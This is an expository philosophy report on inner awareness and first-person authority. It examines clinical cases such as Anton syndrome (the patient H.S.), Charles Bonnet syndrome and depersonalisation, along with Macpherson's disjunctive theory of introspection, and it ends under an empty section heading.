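# Clinical cases in which experience and awareness of it seem to come apart: what they show about inner awareness and first-person authority

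## Inner awareness, first-person authority and what a patient can test

Inner awareness is a person's awareness of their own current experience, as distinct from awareness of what the experience is about. Someone eating a mango is aware of the mango, and has inner awareness if they are also aware of tasting it. Many philosophers hold that people always have some awareness of their experiences, and some of them use this constant awareness to explain why people are authorities on their own minds. Clinical cases challenge both claims. *Consciousness and Inner Awareness* (Farrell and McClelland, 2017) quotes a patient with depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel estranged from themselves, who described being so detached from a pain that it felt like another person's. The patient nevertheless felt the pain and reported it.

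Other patients include blind people who say they see, people who guess correctly about objects they deny seeing, and paralysed people who insist they can move. What these cases can establish depends on the exact claim about inner awareness and on how much we can learn from what patients say.

### The inner-awareness principle

Giustina's *Nature Does Not Yet Say No to Inner Awareness* formulates the claim that a person's mental state is phenomenally conscious only if that person is aware of it. This report calls that claim the inner-awareness principle. A state is phenomenally conscious, or an "experience", if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone sees red or feels pain. The principle rules out experiences that the subject is wholly unaware of, but it leaves open whether a person could seem to be aware of an experience they are not having.

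Someone with a dull headache may forget it during a gripping film and feel it again when the credits roll. A defender of the principle can say either that the person was dimly aware of the pain all along, or that they felt no pain in the meantime and had only the bodily condition that usually causes it. The principle rules out a third description, that the headache went on hurting while the person was completely unaware of it.

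Giustina's *Inner Acquaintance Theories of Consciousness* uses a minimal notion of inner awareness that requires no attention, concepts, inference or introspection, much as a reader can smell a fresh cake while attending to a sentence. A person who never reflects on their own mind can still satisfy the principle.

Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, base the principle on common sense, since nobody would call a pain conscious if the person in pain were wholly unaware of it. Another argument, from memory, goes back to the Buddhist philosopher Dignāga in the fifth or sixth century. People can recall both a piece of music and how it sounded to them, but they can recall an episode of their own past only if they were aware of it at the time. Giustina concludes that if every experience can in principle be recalled later, people are aware of every experience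 when it occurs. The premise that every experience can be recalled is the weak one, because many experiences leave no memory. Defenders can reply that people could have recalled these experiences and merely forgot them, but this is hard to check for the unnoticed experiences in dispute.

### Three theories of what inner awareness is

Philosophers who accept the principle disagree about what inner awareness consists in. The answer matters for patients because it determines whether someone can have inner awareness of an experience that isn't occurring.

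On a higher-order theory, a state is conscious because a separate mental state represents the subject as being in it. In Rosenthal's version the separate state is a thought, usually an unconscious one, with a content like "I am seeing red". Since the thought and the visual state are distinct, either can occur alone. Weisberg and Rosenthal describe three cases in which a person has this thought. In the accurate case the person is in a red visual state, in the inaccurate case the visual state is green, and in the empty case there is no visual state. They hold that it is like seeing red for the subject in all three cases, because how things seem to a person depends on how that person represents their own mind. They note that Macbeth is, in a decent sense, aware of a dagger that does not exist.

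Giustina finds this very implausible, because if an experience appears to you, surely some experience is there. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that people would feel confident of this even if errors happened. People can check sight by touch, but they have no other sense with which to check inner awareness. Weisberg and Rosenthal also cite change blindness, in which people fail to notice an obvious change in an object. The visual system can register the new feature while the person still seems to see the old one. This fits higher-order theory well, though a critic could instead call it a false judgement about what one is seeing.

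Kriegel, in *What is Inner Awareness?*, instead holds a self-representational theory, on which a conscious state represents itself as well as the world. Inner awareness is then part of the experience it is about and cannot occur without it, but it can still misdescribe that experience. Levine, reviewing an earlier book of Kriegel's, explains that a visual state might represent a tomato as having one colour while representing itself as attributing a different colour to the tomato. The person would then experience the colour given in the self-representation. The theory has trouble explaining what unites the components of a conscious state. Weisberg and Rosenthal ask why the component that makes a person aware could not become active by itself, and Levine doubts that two components with different contents make up one state merely because a philosopher counts them as one. If they are right, the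 self-representational theory moves closer to higher-order theory and also allows empty cases, in which inner awareness occurs without the experience it is about. Kidd (2011) defends a version of the self-representational theory on which inner awareness is only contingently free from error.

On an acquaintance theory, inner awareness involves no representation. The notion of acquaintance comes from Bertrand Russell, who held that a person is acquainted with whatever they are aware of directly, without inference. *Renewed Acquaintance* describes his test as whether the person can doubt that the thing exists. People can represent things that do not exist but cannot be acquainted with them, so the theory rules out empty cases, in which a person has inner awareness of an experience that does not exist. Giustina counts this as a main advantage of the theory. A person can still misjudge an experience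 they do have, for example by taking a tickle for an itch.

If a blind patient sincerely says "I see the room", a higher-order theorist can accept that things seem to the patient just as they would in seeing, even if the patient has no visual state. Defenders of either of the other theories have to say either that the patient is having a real experience, perhaps vivid imagery, or that the mistake is in the patient's judgement.

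### Background awareness and first-person authority

Kriegel distinguishes focal from peripheral awareness to explain why people don't notice inner awareness more often if it accompanies every experience. During a saxophone solo at a jazz concert, a listener attends to the saxophone but still hears the piano, bass and drums peripherally. When the piano takes over, the listener's awareness of the saxophone becomes peripheral. On Kriegel's view, inner awareness can also be focal or peripheral, and most of the time it is entirely peripheral, while attention is on the world.

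Kriegel illustrates focal inner awareness by suggesting that you ask a friend to close their eyes and spell "elephant" in their head. You then ask whether the letters are capitals, what colour they are, how much of the background they fill, and whether your friend got as far as the T. The friend answers by inspecting the imagery, and this attentive inner awareness is what people ordinarily call introspection. If you spelled the word while running down a hallway full of alarms and bright flashes, you would be less sure of your answers afterwards, but they would presumably not feel like arbitrary guesses. You would be drawing on a peripheral inner awareness that you had while your attention was elsewhere. A sceptic about this thought experiment could say that you would be remembering the letters and not any awareness of imagining them. Kriegel believes that peripheral inner awareness is constant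 throughout waking life and is a constituent of every experience.

Kriegel also holds that this constant background awareness cannot be wrong, because the character of an experience consists in how it appears to that awareness. Focal awareness can be wrong, as when a person has the introspective impression of feeling irritable but is in fact frustrated and anxious.

First-person authority is the special standing of a person's sincere statements about their own current mental life. Other people presume these statements are true and seldom challenge them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it "glaringly inappropriate" to answer someone who says they feel pain with "do you?" Jongepier and Strijbos (2015), in *Introduction*, distinguish this authority from epistemic privilege, which means that a person's beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their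 beliefs about other people's states.

Peripheral inner awareness promises to explain both. Stoljar, in *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, sets out the reasoning about knowledge step by step, though only to reject it:

1. Whenever you are in a conscious state, you are acquainted with being in it.
2. Acquaintance with a state gives you all the justification you need for believing that you are in it, even if you never get round to the belief.
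3. You will form the belief if the matter interests you, you are capable of the belief, and you have no evidence against it.

A belief formed in this way will typically be knowledge. If listeners also defer to people who know, first-person authority follows. On this view, introspection turns attention to material that the background awareness had already supplied, rather than creating anything new.

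The conditions in step 3 may not hold in clinical cases. Brain damage can leave a person unable to form a belief, or uninterested in the question. A patient could then have an experience and be aware of it in the background, but never make the judgement.

Whether self-knowledge explains first-person authority is also controversial. Richard Moran, as Jongepier and Strijbos report, imagines someone with complete and perfectly reliable telepathy directed at their own mind. He argues that this person would still lack the standing to make up their mind and to endorse or disown an attitude. Dorit Bar-On starts from the fact that sincere statements such as "I'm annoyed" express a state of mind, and treats whether they also amount to knowledge as a further question. If authority comes from making up one's mind or expressing it, evidence against constant inner awareness need not undermine it. But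 these accounts look stronger for beliefs and intentions than for perception. People can settle what they intend by deciding, but they can't decide whether they saw a flash, and a listener who relies on "I saw a flash" needs the speaker to be right.

People can still be wrong about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self Knowledge* gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but comes to believe that she distrusts her because someone else says so. Kate formed this false belief from testimony, which other people could also use to form beliefs about her mind. For this reason, philosophers who argue that self-knowledge is especially secure usually limit the claim to beliefs that a person forms in an exclusively first-personal way.

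### Reasons to reject the principle

First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye explain experience by how a mental state represents the world, without requiring awareness of the state itself. Dretske holds that conscious states are states people are conscious *with*, and that people need not be conscious *of* them. The main support for this approach is the transparency of experience, which *Representationalism, peripheral awareness, and the transparency of experience* (Gennaro, 2007) illustrates with a blue sky. Someone who turns their attention from the sky to their experience of it finds only the blueness of the sky. If that is right, there is nothing further for a person to be inwardly aware of.

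Gennaro accepts that some self-awareness accompanies outward-looking experience but denies that it is conscious. Someone absorbed in a computer screen, he argues, is dimly conscious of the keyboard and the books on the desk but not of their own seeing. He therefore prefers the higher-order view, which holds that this self-awareness is normally unconscious.

Stoljar argues directly against the link between experience and awareness. To say that there is something it is like to be in a state means, roughly, that the person feels a certain way in virtue of being in it, and this does not imply that the person is aware of the state. If pain came with acquaintance, Stoljar argues, an animal that can suffer but cannot reason would have good reason to believe that it is in pain, and so ought to believe this, although it is incapable of any such belief. Stoljar proposes instead that rational agents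 have a capacity to believe that they are in a conscious state when they are in one, without any intermediate awareness, much as they have a capacity to avoid obvious contradictions. This account also applies to states that may have no felt character. For example, a person can know by introspection that they believe Sacramento is the capital of California.

In *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, Gertler (2012) argues more modestly that Kriegel's case does not exclude a less radical account of how consciousness and awareness are related, and that the central benefits of the self-representational theory are available without the claim that people are aware of all their conscious states. As Stoljar reads Gertler, acquaintance applies only to conscious states that are open to introspection, which would leave room for experiences that their subjects are unaware of.

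Introspection probably cannot settle whether inner awareness is present in all unreflective experience. Chaturvedi points out in *Attentional structuring, subjectivity, and the ubiquity of reflexive inner awareness* that turning attention to a peripheral inner awareness makes it focal, so it may be impossible to observe it while it is still peripheral. Farrell and McClelland distinguish three views. Universalism holds that inner awareness is present in all unreflective experience, typicalism allows exceptions when something disrupts ordinary experience, and absentism confines inner awareness to introspection. If the best explanation of a patient's symptoms were that their experience lacks inner awareness, universalism would be false and typicalism would gain support.

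### From stimulus to report

What an investigator hears from a patient stands at the end of a chain:

stimulus → experience → inner awareness → introspective judgement → report

Light reaches the eye, the person has a visual experience, they are aware of having it, they judge that they see a light, and they say so. This order reflects dependence more than time, since self-representational and acquaintance theorists hold that the awareness comes no later than the experience. A first-order theorist would leave out the step in which the person is aware of having the experience.

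Inner awareness of an experience is different from a judgement about it, though the two are easily confused. *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness* (Giustina and Kriegel 2017) contrasts introspecting your hunger with introspecting *that* you are hungry. You can introspect your hunger without applying any concept to it, but you cannot directly put it into words. Once you apply the concept of hunger, you have a judgement you can state. Someone smelling durian for the first time may be well aware of the experience but unable to say what it is like. A stimulus can also affect what a person does without producing an experience, and a person can reach a judgement about their own mind without relying on inner awareness, either from hearsay, like Kate, or from watching their own behaviour.

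Patients' reports also concern different things, and inner awareness bears on them unequally.

- A current experience: "I see a light." If there is such a thing as inner awareness, this is what it is awareness of.
- The absence of an experience: "I see nothing on the left." There is no experience here to be aware of, so the speaker has to judge from failing to find one.
- A change from the past: "My sight is as good as ever." The speaker needs a memory of earlier experience and a comparison with the present.
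- An ability: "I can lift my left arm." This is a prediction about the body, and it may be false whatever the speaker now feels.
- The cause of an action: "I got up because I was thirsty." The speaker may be aware of the thirst, but that the thirst moved them is a further claim.

Giustina and Kriegel draw a similar boundary when they reserve the term "phenomenal beliefs" for beliefs about the felt qualities of one's current conscious states, which excludes a belief about how pleasant yesterday's orange juice was. Many causes are unconscious, and Kriegel says people can only infer their unconscious states, as when someone notices how they have been treating a friend and realises they bear a grudge. A patient who is wrong about an ability or a cause therefore does not yet provide evidence against the inner-awareness principle. Such a patient does show how far people's confident claims about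 themselves go beyond what inner awareness could support.

### Which cases would refute the principle

For reports about current experience there are four possibilities.

| | The person judges that the experience is present | The person judges that the experience is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience present** | The judgement is correct. | The principle is false if the person also lacks inner awareness of the experience. If they have it, only the judgement is wrong. |
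| **Experience absent** | The judgement is wrong. The principle stands. | The judgement is correct. |

A case could refute the principle only if the patient had an experience and judged it absent, but that mistaken judgement would not be enough. A patient might be peripherally aware of a faint flash and still conclude that nothing happened because they were inattentive or unsure. An investigator would have to show that the patient experienced the flash without being aware, even in the background, of experiencing it.

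A case in which someone wrongly judges that they are having an experience cannot refute the principle, which applies only to experiences that occur. But if the judgement rested on a real inner awareness, with no experience for it to be an awareness of, the case would count against the self-representational and acquaintance theories and would give the higher-order theory an example of its empty case. Weisberg and Rosenthal would want to move such a patient to the other row, because if it is like seeing for the patient, then there is something it is like, and on the ordinary definition that is an experience, whatever the visual system is doing.

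Both kinds of error can weaken first-person authority, because in each the speaker sincerely says something about their own current experience that a listener would be wrong to accept. Occasional errors are compatible with a general presumption that such statements are true, so a kind of error counts against authority only if it is frequent or the speaker has no way to detect it.

The patient with depersonalisation belongs in the top left cell. The patient felt the pain and reported it, but lacked the sense that it was their own. Farrell and McClelland distinguish awareness of an experience from awareness of oneself as its owner, and the bare principle requires only the first. The case is some evidence against stronger versions of the principle. Weisberg and Rosenthal require that a person be aware of *themselves* as being in the state, and Kriegel holds that inner awareness represents an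 experience as occurring "in me". But this evidence is limited, since people with depersonalisation typically say that it is *as if* the pain were someone else's and know that it is not.

An investigator cannot tell from a report alone which row a patient belongs in. A patient who had no experience would say "I saw nothing", and so would a patient who had one and misjudged it. Even the column may be unclear, because some patients answer "yes" only when the signal is strong, others use "see" more strictly than the investigator does, and others answer from a memory that has already faded.

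For the row, then, the investigator has to rely on what patients can do and how their brains respond. This evidence is also inconclusive, because a correct guess shows that the brain has processed a stimulus, which can happen without any experience. Giustina discusses patients with blindsight, who seem able to attend to objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, and takes this attention to be unconscious. Someone who rejects the principle could read the same behaviour as a sign of experience without awareness. A defender will disagree, because they take a complete lack of awareness to prove that there was no experience. A patient's case can settle the disagreement only if there is a reason to credit the patient with the experience that doesn't depend on already accepting or rejecting the principle.

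## Anton syndrome: blind patients who say they see

In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described a woman who did not notice that she had gone blind. Her sight had failed severely and then completely. The loss hardly affected her, though she complained a great deal about other things. When Anton held up an object, she tried to touch it and made no effort to recognise it by looking. Like many blind people, she had become experienced at guessing. She calmly said that she could see the objects, but almost daily examinations proved that she could not. She did acknowledge her difficulty with words.

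Anton syndrome is blindness without awareness of being blind. It is a form of anosognosia, unawareness of one's own deficit after illness or brain damage. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites an ancient case from Seneca, who wrote of a woman called Harpaste. She suddenly went blind, did not know it, and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark.

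One explanation is that these patients know they are blind and cannot bear to admit it. Bayne, in *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*, objects that their denials are too selective for this. Anton's patient admitted her trouble with words, and it would be ad hoc to suppose that she was just less willing to admit her blindness. A general ranking of how frightening losses are, with blindness above trouble with words, won't explain who denies what either. Among patients who have lost half their visual field and the use of one side of the body, some deny only the visual loss and others deny only the paralysis.

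### What damage causes it

Most patients with Anton syndrome have working eyes. Their blindness usually results from damage to both occipital lobes, which are at the back of the brain and contain the primary visual cortex. According to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, the most common cause of this damage is a stroke affecting both of the arteries that supply the region. The pupils may still respond to light because that reflex does not depend on the visual cortex.

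The two occipital lobes can be damaged at different times. Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a 61-year-old man with old damage at the back of the left hemisphere who then had a bleed at the back of the right one. He could recognise objects by touch but not by sight, and he did not blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes. On his fifth day in hospital he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and he said that he could see. When shown a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had been right. He regained some sight over the following weeks and then acknowledged that his vision was poor. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out that delirium affected some of his answers, which is a common difficulty with patients examined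 soon after a stroke.

The syndrome is rare, and *Insights into Anton Syndrome* (Atallah, Badary and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 cases. Most people who lose their sight through occipital damage do not deny it, so something besides the blindness must be wrong in those who do. *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* (Pini, Bisio and colleagues, 2023) found that the syndrome depends on damage to both occipital lobes together with a disconnection of frontal and parietal regions that control attention. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues, 2023) compared 267 lesion locations from people with visual loss or weakness, some aware of the deficit and some not. It linked unawareness of visual loss to the posterior cingulate and to visual association cortex, which processes signals after the primary visual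 cortex, and unawareness of both kinds of deficit to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which have roles in memory. Both studies inferred the connections from scans of healthy people, not of the patients. The results suggest which networks matter but do not show what patients experience when they say "I see".

### Patient H.S.

The patient philosophers discuss most is H.S., a 46-year-old woman. *Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak, 1995) describes her case. Strokes on both sides of her brain had left her completely blind, but she denied that she was blind. A scan showed that her primary visual cortex was gone except for small remnants on the left.

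In one conversation, the examiner asked H.S. what she could see of him. She mentioned his head and a white coat. He was wearing one, but doctors usually do, and Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, thinks she relied on that general knowledge. The examiner then covered his face with a black fan and kept asking questions. H.S. said she saw his eyes. When he asked whether he wore glasses, she thought not, but when he asked whether she could *see* this, she was no longer sure. She did not think he had a beard. She said she saw his face, that it was rather tanned, and that his haircut was normal.

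Later he opened and shut a pair of scissors so that she could hear them, and she asked whether they were scissors. When he asked whether she saw them, she said, "Only vaguely. I guessed a little." He then hid them silently under the table and asked what she could see of them. She described handles at the top and the cutting part below, and when he asked whether she was seeing this, she said yes. He also jingled a bunch of small keys and then moved them out of sight. H.S. described a single key with a big ring and a dark bit, and said she was seeing that it was a key.

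On a third occasion the examiner held up a comb. H.S. said it was a small exercise book. She thought something was written on the cover, but she did not know what. As the questions went on, she added that the letters were small, with no capitals, and that the script was Latin. The examiner asked whether the image might come from her memory, with no exercise book there. She replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book".

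These conversations show clearly that H.S. could not see the things she described, but it is much harder to establish what she experienced while describing them. According to Goldenberg and colleagues, she recognised that her visual sensations were unlike normal sight but would not accept that they were only mental images.

Her claims combine two judgements that Macpherson separates. One is that she is seeing, which requires a suitable connection between her and the scissors. The other is that she is having a visual experience, which a person can also have in a dream or a hallucination. The first judgement was false, but the two main readings of her case differ on whether the second was too.

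### First reading: imagery mistaken for sight

Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that H.S. had visual images and mistook them for sight. When she heard scissors, the sound called up an image of scissors, which she took for the scissors themselves. On this reading, she was right that she was having a visual experience but mistaken about its source.

Her imagery had survived. She correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects, which people normally answer by picturing the thing. *Cortical blindness and visual imagery*, published by Chatterjee and Southwood in 1995, describes three more cortically blind patients who could still form visual images from memory. Goldenberg and colleagues were more cautious about whether imagery can survive without any primary visual cortex, since H.S. had small islands of it left. The reading needs only that she could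 form images. The tests show that she could, but they cannot show that she was forming one when she described the exercise book.

Bayne finds the suggestion very reasonable, and compares it with the way the brain fills in the blind spot in every healthy eye. But he thinks it doesn't explain everything. H.S.'s supposed sight was useless for guiding her actions, which should have alerted her that the images came from her own mind. So she must have had some further impairment that kept her from drawing that conclusion.

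This fits the two-factor theory, a common theory of delusions. The first factor is an odd experience that suggests a false belief, and the second is a fault in reasoning that stops the person from giving the belief up. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a patient's spouse may come to feel unfamiliar, and the patient concludes that an impostor has replaced them. In Anton syndrome, the odd experience would be the imagery, and the second factor would explain why neither the doctors' word nor the patient's own sense of touch corrects the belief.

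### Second reading: no visual experience at all

On Macpherson's reading, H.S. had no visual experience and confabulated, meaning that she sincerely gave a false account. Macpherson notes that people are prone to confabulate when they lack information about something they are asked to explain, as when some split-brain patients explain their own actions. On this reading, H.S.'s brain damage led her to give reports that fitted what she already believed about doctors, scissors and books, and both of her judgements were false.

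Macpherson's main evidence is that H.S.'s reports follow what she hears, what other people tell her, and leading questions. She claims to see the examiner's eyes but cannot tell by looking whether the examiner is wearing glasses. Defenders of the imagery reading will reply that the experience itself changes with each new piece of information. Macpherson answers that a patient would then see a doctor, hear him mention that he is bald, and suddenly see a bald head. If a colleague said that the doctor was lying and had long hair, the patient would now see long hair. Anyone with normal reasoning would find this disturbing and mention it, but patients with Anton syndrome do not.

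The argument is strong against the idea that H.S. had something like ordinary vision, but weaker against the idea that she had mental imagery, because images do behave this way. If a friend describes a doctor over the telephone, you may picture a face without settling whether it has glasses, then add them when your friend mentions them. This isn't disturbing, because you know you are imagining. If H.S. was imagining, we need to explain only why she didn't know it, and her defenders already assume some fault that would account for that.

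Neither reading easily explains when she hedged. She admitted to guessing while the scissors were still in front of her, but was confident after they had gone. Describing the parts of a pair of scissors may have led her to form a clearer image. But the second question, about what she could *see* of the scissors, also implied that she saw them, and a person who confabulates may go along with that.

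Macpherson also claims that the second reading is simpler because it does without the visual experience. But the difference in simplicity is smaller than it looks, since she grants that more than one fault is needed to explain the syndrome. There may be as many as four if patients lack visual experience, judge that they have it, judge that they are seeing, and hold on to these beliefs against the evidence. She disputes the claim that one of the factors is a conscious visual experience.

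### The comparison with Charles Bonnet syndrome

Macpherson's other argument is based on Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much or all of their vision, but are otherwise psychologically normal, have vivid, complex visual hallucinations. They know that these experiences are not sight. If having a visual experience were enough to explain why patients with Anton syndrome think they can see, people with Charles Bonnet syndrome should think so too.

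Teunisse, Cruysberg et al. (1996), in *Visual hallucinations in psychologically normal people*, screened 505 patients at a clinic for people with poor sight and studied 60 who met the criteria for Charles Bonnet syndrome. The patients saw people, animals, plants and whole scenes. Some hallucinations were ordinary, such as a bottle or a hat, and others were strange, such as two miniature policemen guiding a tiny villain to a tiny prison van. Only a fifth of the patients said that the hallucinations were less clear than real objects. Yet 49 of the 60 said they had always known at once that what they saw was unreal. The other 11 had sometimes been briefly deceived, but other people could easily correct them.

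Macpherson points out that greater vividness cannot explain why the patients with Anton syndrome are the ones who believe they can see, because they often describe what they see as vague or blurred. A difference in control cannot explain it either, since neither group produces its experiences at will. A visual experience alone is therefore not enough to make a person believe that they see.

This supports the confabulation reading less than it may seem to. The study admitted only people with at least partial insight and no delusions, so it could not have included many who took their hallucinations for reality. This selection probably did not produce the whole result, though, because the screening excluded only one person for lack of insight, who also heard things that were not there. The patients also had poor sight rather than total blindness. Unlike H.S., they could compare a hallucination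 with what they still saw, and many could make one stop by closing their eyes or approaching it.

The 11 patients who mistook their hallucinations for real objects provide some support for the imagery reading. They did so only when the hallucinated objects looked ordinary and fitted realistically into their surroundings. One woman watched cows in a meadow from her window and complained to her maid that the farmer was cruel to leave them out in the middle of a very cold winter. The maid saw no cows. H.S.'s scissors, keys and tanned doctor were also ordinary things where one would expect them. But the woman at the window conceded her mistake at once, in embarrassment, whereas H.S. rejected the examiner's direct suggestion that she might be remembering an image.

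Michel and colleagues think the difference may lie in reality monitoring, the capacity to tell signals generated by one's own brain from signals that come through the senses. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome would have kept this capacity, and some patients with Anton syndrome would have lost it. That would answer Macpherson's objection, and it makes the fault in H.S.'s reasoning more specific. But Michel and colleagues do not extend the imagery reading to everyone. Many patients who are unaware of visual loss describe no objects that aren't there. One man, who showed little sign of imagery, could not say how many fingers a doctor was holding up and declined to try. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and repeated the claim. Recovery is also hard to explain on the imagery reading, since patients who regain awareness of their blindness do not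 specifically report that their images have stopped or that they have recognised them as images.

H.S. probably did have imagery, since her capacity for it had survived and it would explain the content of her descriptions. She also insisted that her sensations were visual, but this is the weakest evidence, because the question is whether she was reliable about her own experience. For a patient who says only "I can see well", Macpherson's reading is at least as plausible, and Anton syndrome may well include patients of both kinds.

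### Shoemaker's sceptical argument

If even one patient can be sure they are having a visual experience when they are not, a worry about self-knowledge becomes harder to dismiss. Macpherson takes this worry from Sydney Shoemaker, who in 1975 considered what would follow if a state could do everything an experience does without being one.

A state's functional role consists of what causes it and what it causes. Roughly, bodily damage causes pain, and pain causes crying, running away and the judgement that one is in pain, which causes one to say "I'm in pain". An ersatz pain would have all the same causes and effects but would not feel like anything. Someone with an ersatz pain would therefore judge that they were in pain just as confidently as someone who really was. Shoemaker asked what would then entitle you to reject the suggestion that your own pains are ersatz, or even that nobody has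 ever felt anything. He found this scepticism intolerable and concluded that ersatz states are impossible.

Macpherson extends the argument to zombies, which in philosophy are creatures with the same functional organisation as human beings and no experiences at all:

1. If zombies are possible, ersatz states are possible.
2. If ersatz states are possible, we do not know whether we have experiences.
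3. We do know that we have experiences.
4. So ersatz states are not possible, and therefore zombies are not possible either.

The argument is valid and each premise looks reasonable, but Macpherson has two reasons to resist the conclusion. First, zombies seem conceivable, which is some reason to think them possible. Second, some real people, those with Anton syndrome, seem to have the troubling feature of ersatz states. H.S. is not a zombie, since she hears and feels, and none of her states plays the whole role of vision. But on the confabulation reading, she is convinced that she has an experience she lacks, and Shoemaker's worry needs only this. Macpherson adds that even if the reading is false, it shows that such a case could occur. This does not follow if "could occur" means consistent with the laws of nature, because a coherent description of a patient does not show that brains can work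 that way.

The quickest answer to the sceptic is that a mere possibility of error does not destroy knowledge. On a reliabilist theory, for instance, you know you have an experience if the process by which you form the belief is reliable. Macpherson finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that you know *if* certain conditions hold, and you cannot check whether they do. That may be the best anyone can do for knowledge of the outside world, but Macpherson holds that you know you are having experiences whatever the conditions. Suppose you were the only person on Earth with experiences and everyone else was a zombie. Introspection would mislead almost everyone who used it, but you would still know that you were having experiences. Macpherson admits that this intuition is controversial and does not argue for it, and readers who do not share it have less need of the theory that follows.

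### Macpherson's disjunctive theory of introspection

Macpherson borrows a strategy from disjunctivists about perception. They hold that seeing a table and having a perfect hallucination of one are different kinds of mental state, because the table is part of the first but not the second. They hold this even though the person hallucinating cannot tell the difference. Macpherson does not accept this view of perception, but makes a similar claim about introspection.

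In the good case, a person has an experience, introspects, and judges that they are having it. The felt character of the experience is literally part of this judgement, so the judgement cannot occur without the experience, just as a quotation cannot occur without the words it quotes. The judgement also does not represent the experience in a way that could be inaccurate.

In the bad case the person has no such experience, so the judgement lacks a part it needs and cannot occur. The person instead forms a "pseudo-judgement", a state that they cannot tell from a real judgement by reflection and that may lead to the same words. If H.S. asks herself whether she really judges that she is having a visual experience, she forms another pseudo-judgement, which she again cannot tell from a real one. In the good case, the experience becomes part of each further judgement the person makes about the judgement.

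The sceptic assumes that if a person in the bad case cannot tell which case they are in, a person in the good case can't either. Macpherson denies this. Some drunk people cannot tell whether they are drunk or sober because being drunk impairs the ability they would need, but it doesn't follow that sober people can never tell. Macpherson takes a similar example from Bernard Williams. In many ordinary dreams people cannot tell whether they are dreaming, but when awake they can often tell that they are awake. At the extreme, you can know that you are alive even though you will not be able to know that you are dead. In the same way, a sighted person can know by reflection that they have visual experience, even though H.S. cannot discover by reflection that she has none.

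On this theory, Shoemaker's conclusion holds for only one of two kinds of zombie. Macpherson accepts that "limited zombies" are possible. These creatures lack experience but share our functional organisation, provided its description mentions only some inner state that leads to the words "I'm in pain". That state would be a judgement in a human being but a pseudo-judgement in a limited zombie. Unlimited zombies, which would have to make the genuine judgement that they are having experiences, are impossible. Which premise of the argument fails then depends on how ersatz states are defined. If they must cause a genuine judgement, the first premise is false, because limited zombies are possible without such states. Otherwise the second is false, because ersatz states then do not undermine our knowledge.

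### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that H.S. plainly does judge that she is having visual experiences, since she says so and maintains it when someone offers her another explanation. Macpherson replies that people can be wrong about whether they have managed to think something. Some philosophers hold that if you say "that is a banana" when there is nothing in front of you, you have expressed no thought, because a thought of this kind needs an object. On Macpherson's theory, H.S. likewise fails to make the judgement, because the experience that would have been part of it is missing.

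Macpherson allows that H.S. can understand and consider the thought that she is having a visual experience, because H.S. remembers what seeing is like. It may then seem odd that H.S. cannot judge this thought to be true. Macpherson answers that there are other cases of this kind. Many people think that you can entertain an explicit contradiction but cannot consciously believe one. The comparison is limited, though, because people who entertain a contradiction do not go on to assert it sincerely and defend it against a doctor. H.S. does both with her claim to see, which is why she looks like someone with a belief.

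For anyone still unconvinced, Macpherson offers a milder version of the theory, in which pseudo-judgements are judgements, but radically different in kind from the "full-blown" ones that contain an experience. She suspects that little would be lost. That seems right for the answer to the sceptic, which depends on the difference between the two states and not on what we call them. But the milder version allows people to judge falsely that they are having an experience, which the original theory ruled out.

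The account of the bad case also has a gap. Macpherson explains a pseudo-judgement as a state that one cannot know by reflection to be different from a genuine judgement. Someone in a deep coma cannot know anything by reflection, so all their states would meet this condition, yet they are surely not pseudo-judging that they see. Macpherson treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and suggests very tentatively that the person must also be disposed to say something like "I am having an experience". H.S. meets that requirement, but we learn little from this about what goes on in her mind.

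The sceptic can also object that H.S. is convinced she sees. If someone told her about Macpherson's theory, she could well conclude that she was in the good case, where the person really has the visual experience. Macpherson answers that a sighted person has something different to go on, because the experience is present in their judgement and is their ground for making it. This explains how a sighted person can know that they have the experience, but it does not give H.S. a way to find out that she is wrong, and the theory implies that reflection never could.

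### What each reading implies for inner awareness

H.S.'s case is consistent with the inner-awareness principle on either reading. If she had imagery, she was aware of that experience but misjudged what kind it was. If she had no visual experience, the principle does not apply.

The confabulation reading bears on what inner awareness is. Acquaintance and self-representational theorists can accept it only if H.S.'s conviction arose in judgement rather than from inner awareness. Macpherson's theory suits them because it holds that a genuine introspective judgement is in direct contact with the experience, while a pseudo-judgement is in contact with nothing. But the theory does not support the principle, because Macpherson allows that someone might have an experience and fail to judge that they do, or even judge that they do not.

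Higher-order theorists such as Rosenthal can give a third description of H.S. as an empty case, in which her thought that she was seeing scissors was enough to make it like seeing scissors for her. On this description, she had the experience that Macpherson says she lacked. All three descriptions predict that she will say "yes" when asked whether she sees the scissors, so her answers are not evidence for one over the others. Evidence that her visual areas were inactive while she answered would count against imagery, but it would be consistent with the other two descriptions.

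A patient who made the opposite mistake would be a better test of the principle. Bayne discusses a possible case, which Hartmann and colleagues described in 1991 as "inverse Anton's syndrome". The man said that he was completely blind, but he could name objects, colours and famous faces in one part of his visual field, and he insisted that he did it by feel. Bayne thinks the most natural interpretation is that he had conscious visual experiences to which he lacked introspective access, but allows that his visual states may have been unconscious. Even on the first interpretation, the case would count against the principle only if he also lacked awareness of these experiences in the background of attention, and his denials cannot show that.

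### What each reading implies for authority

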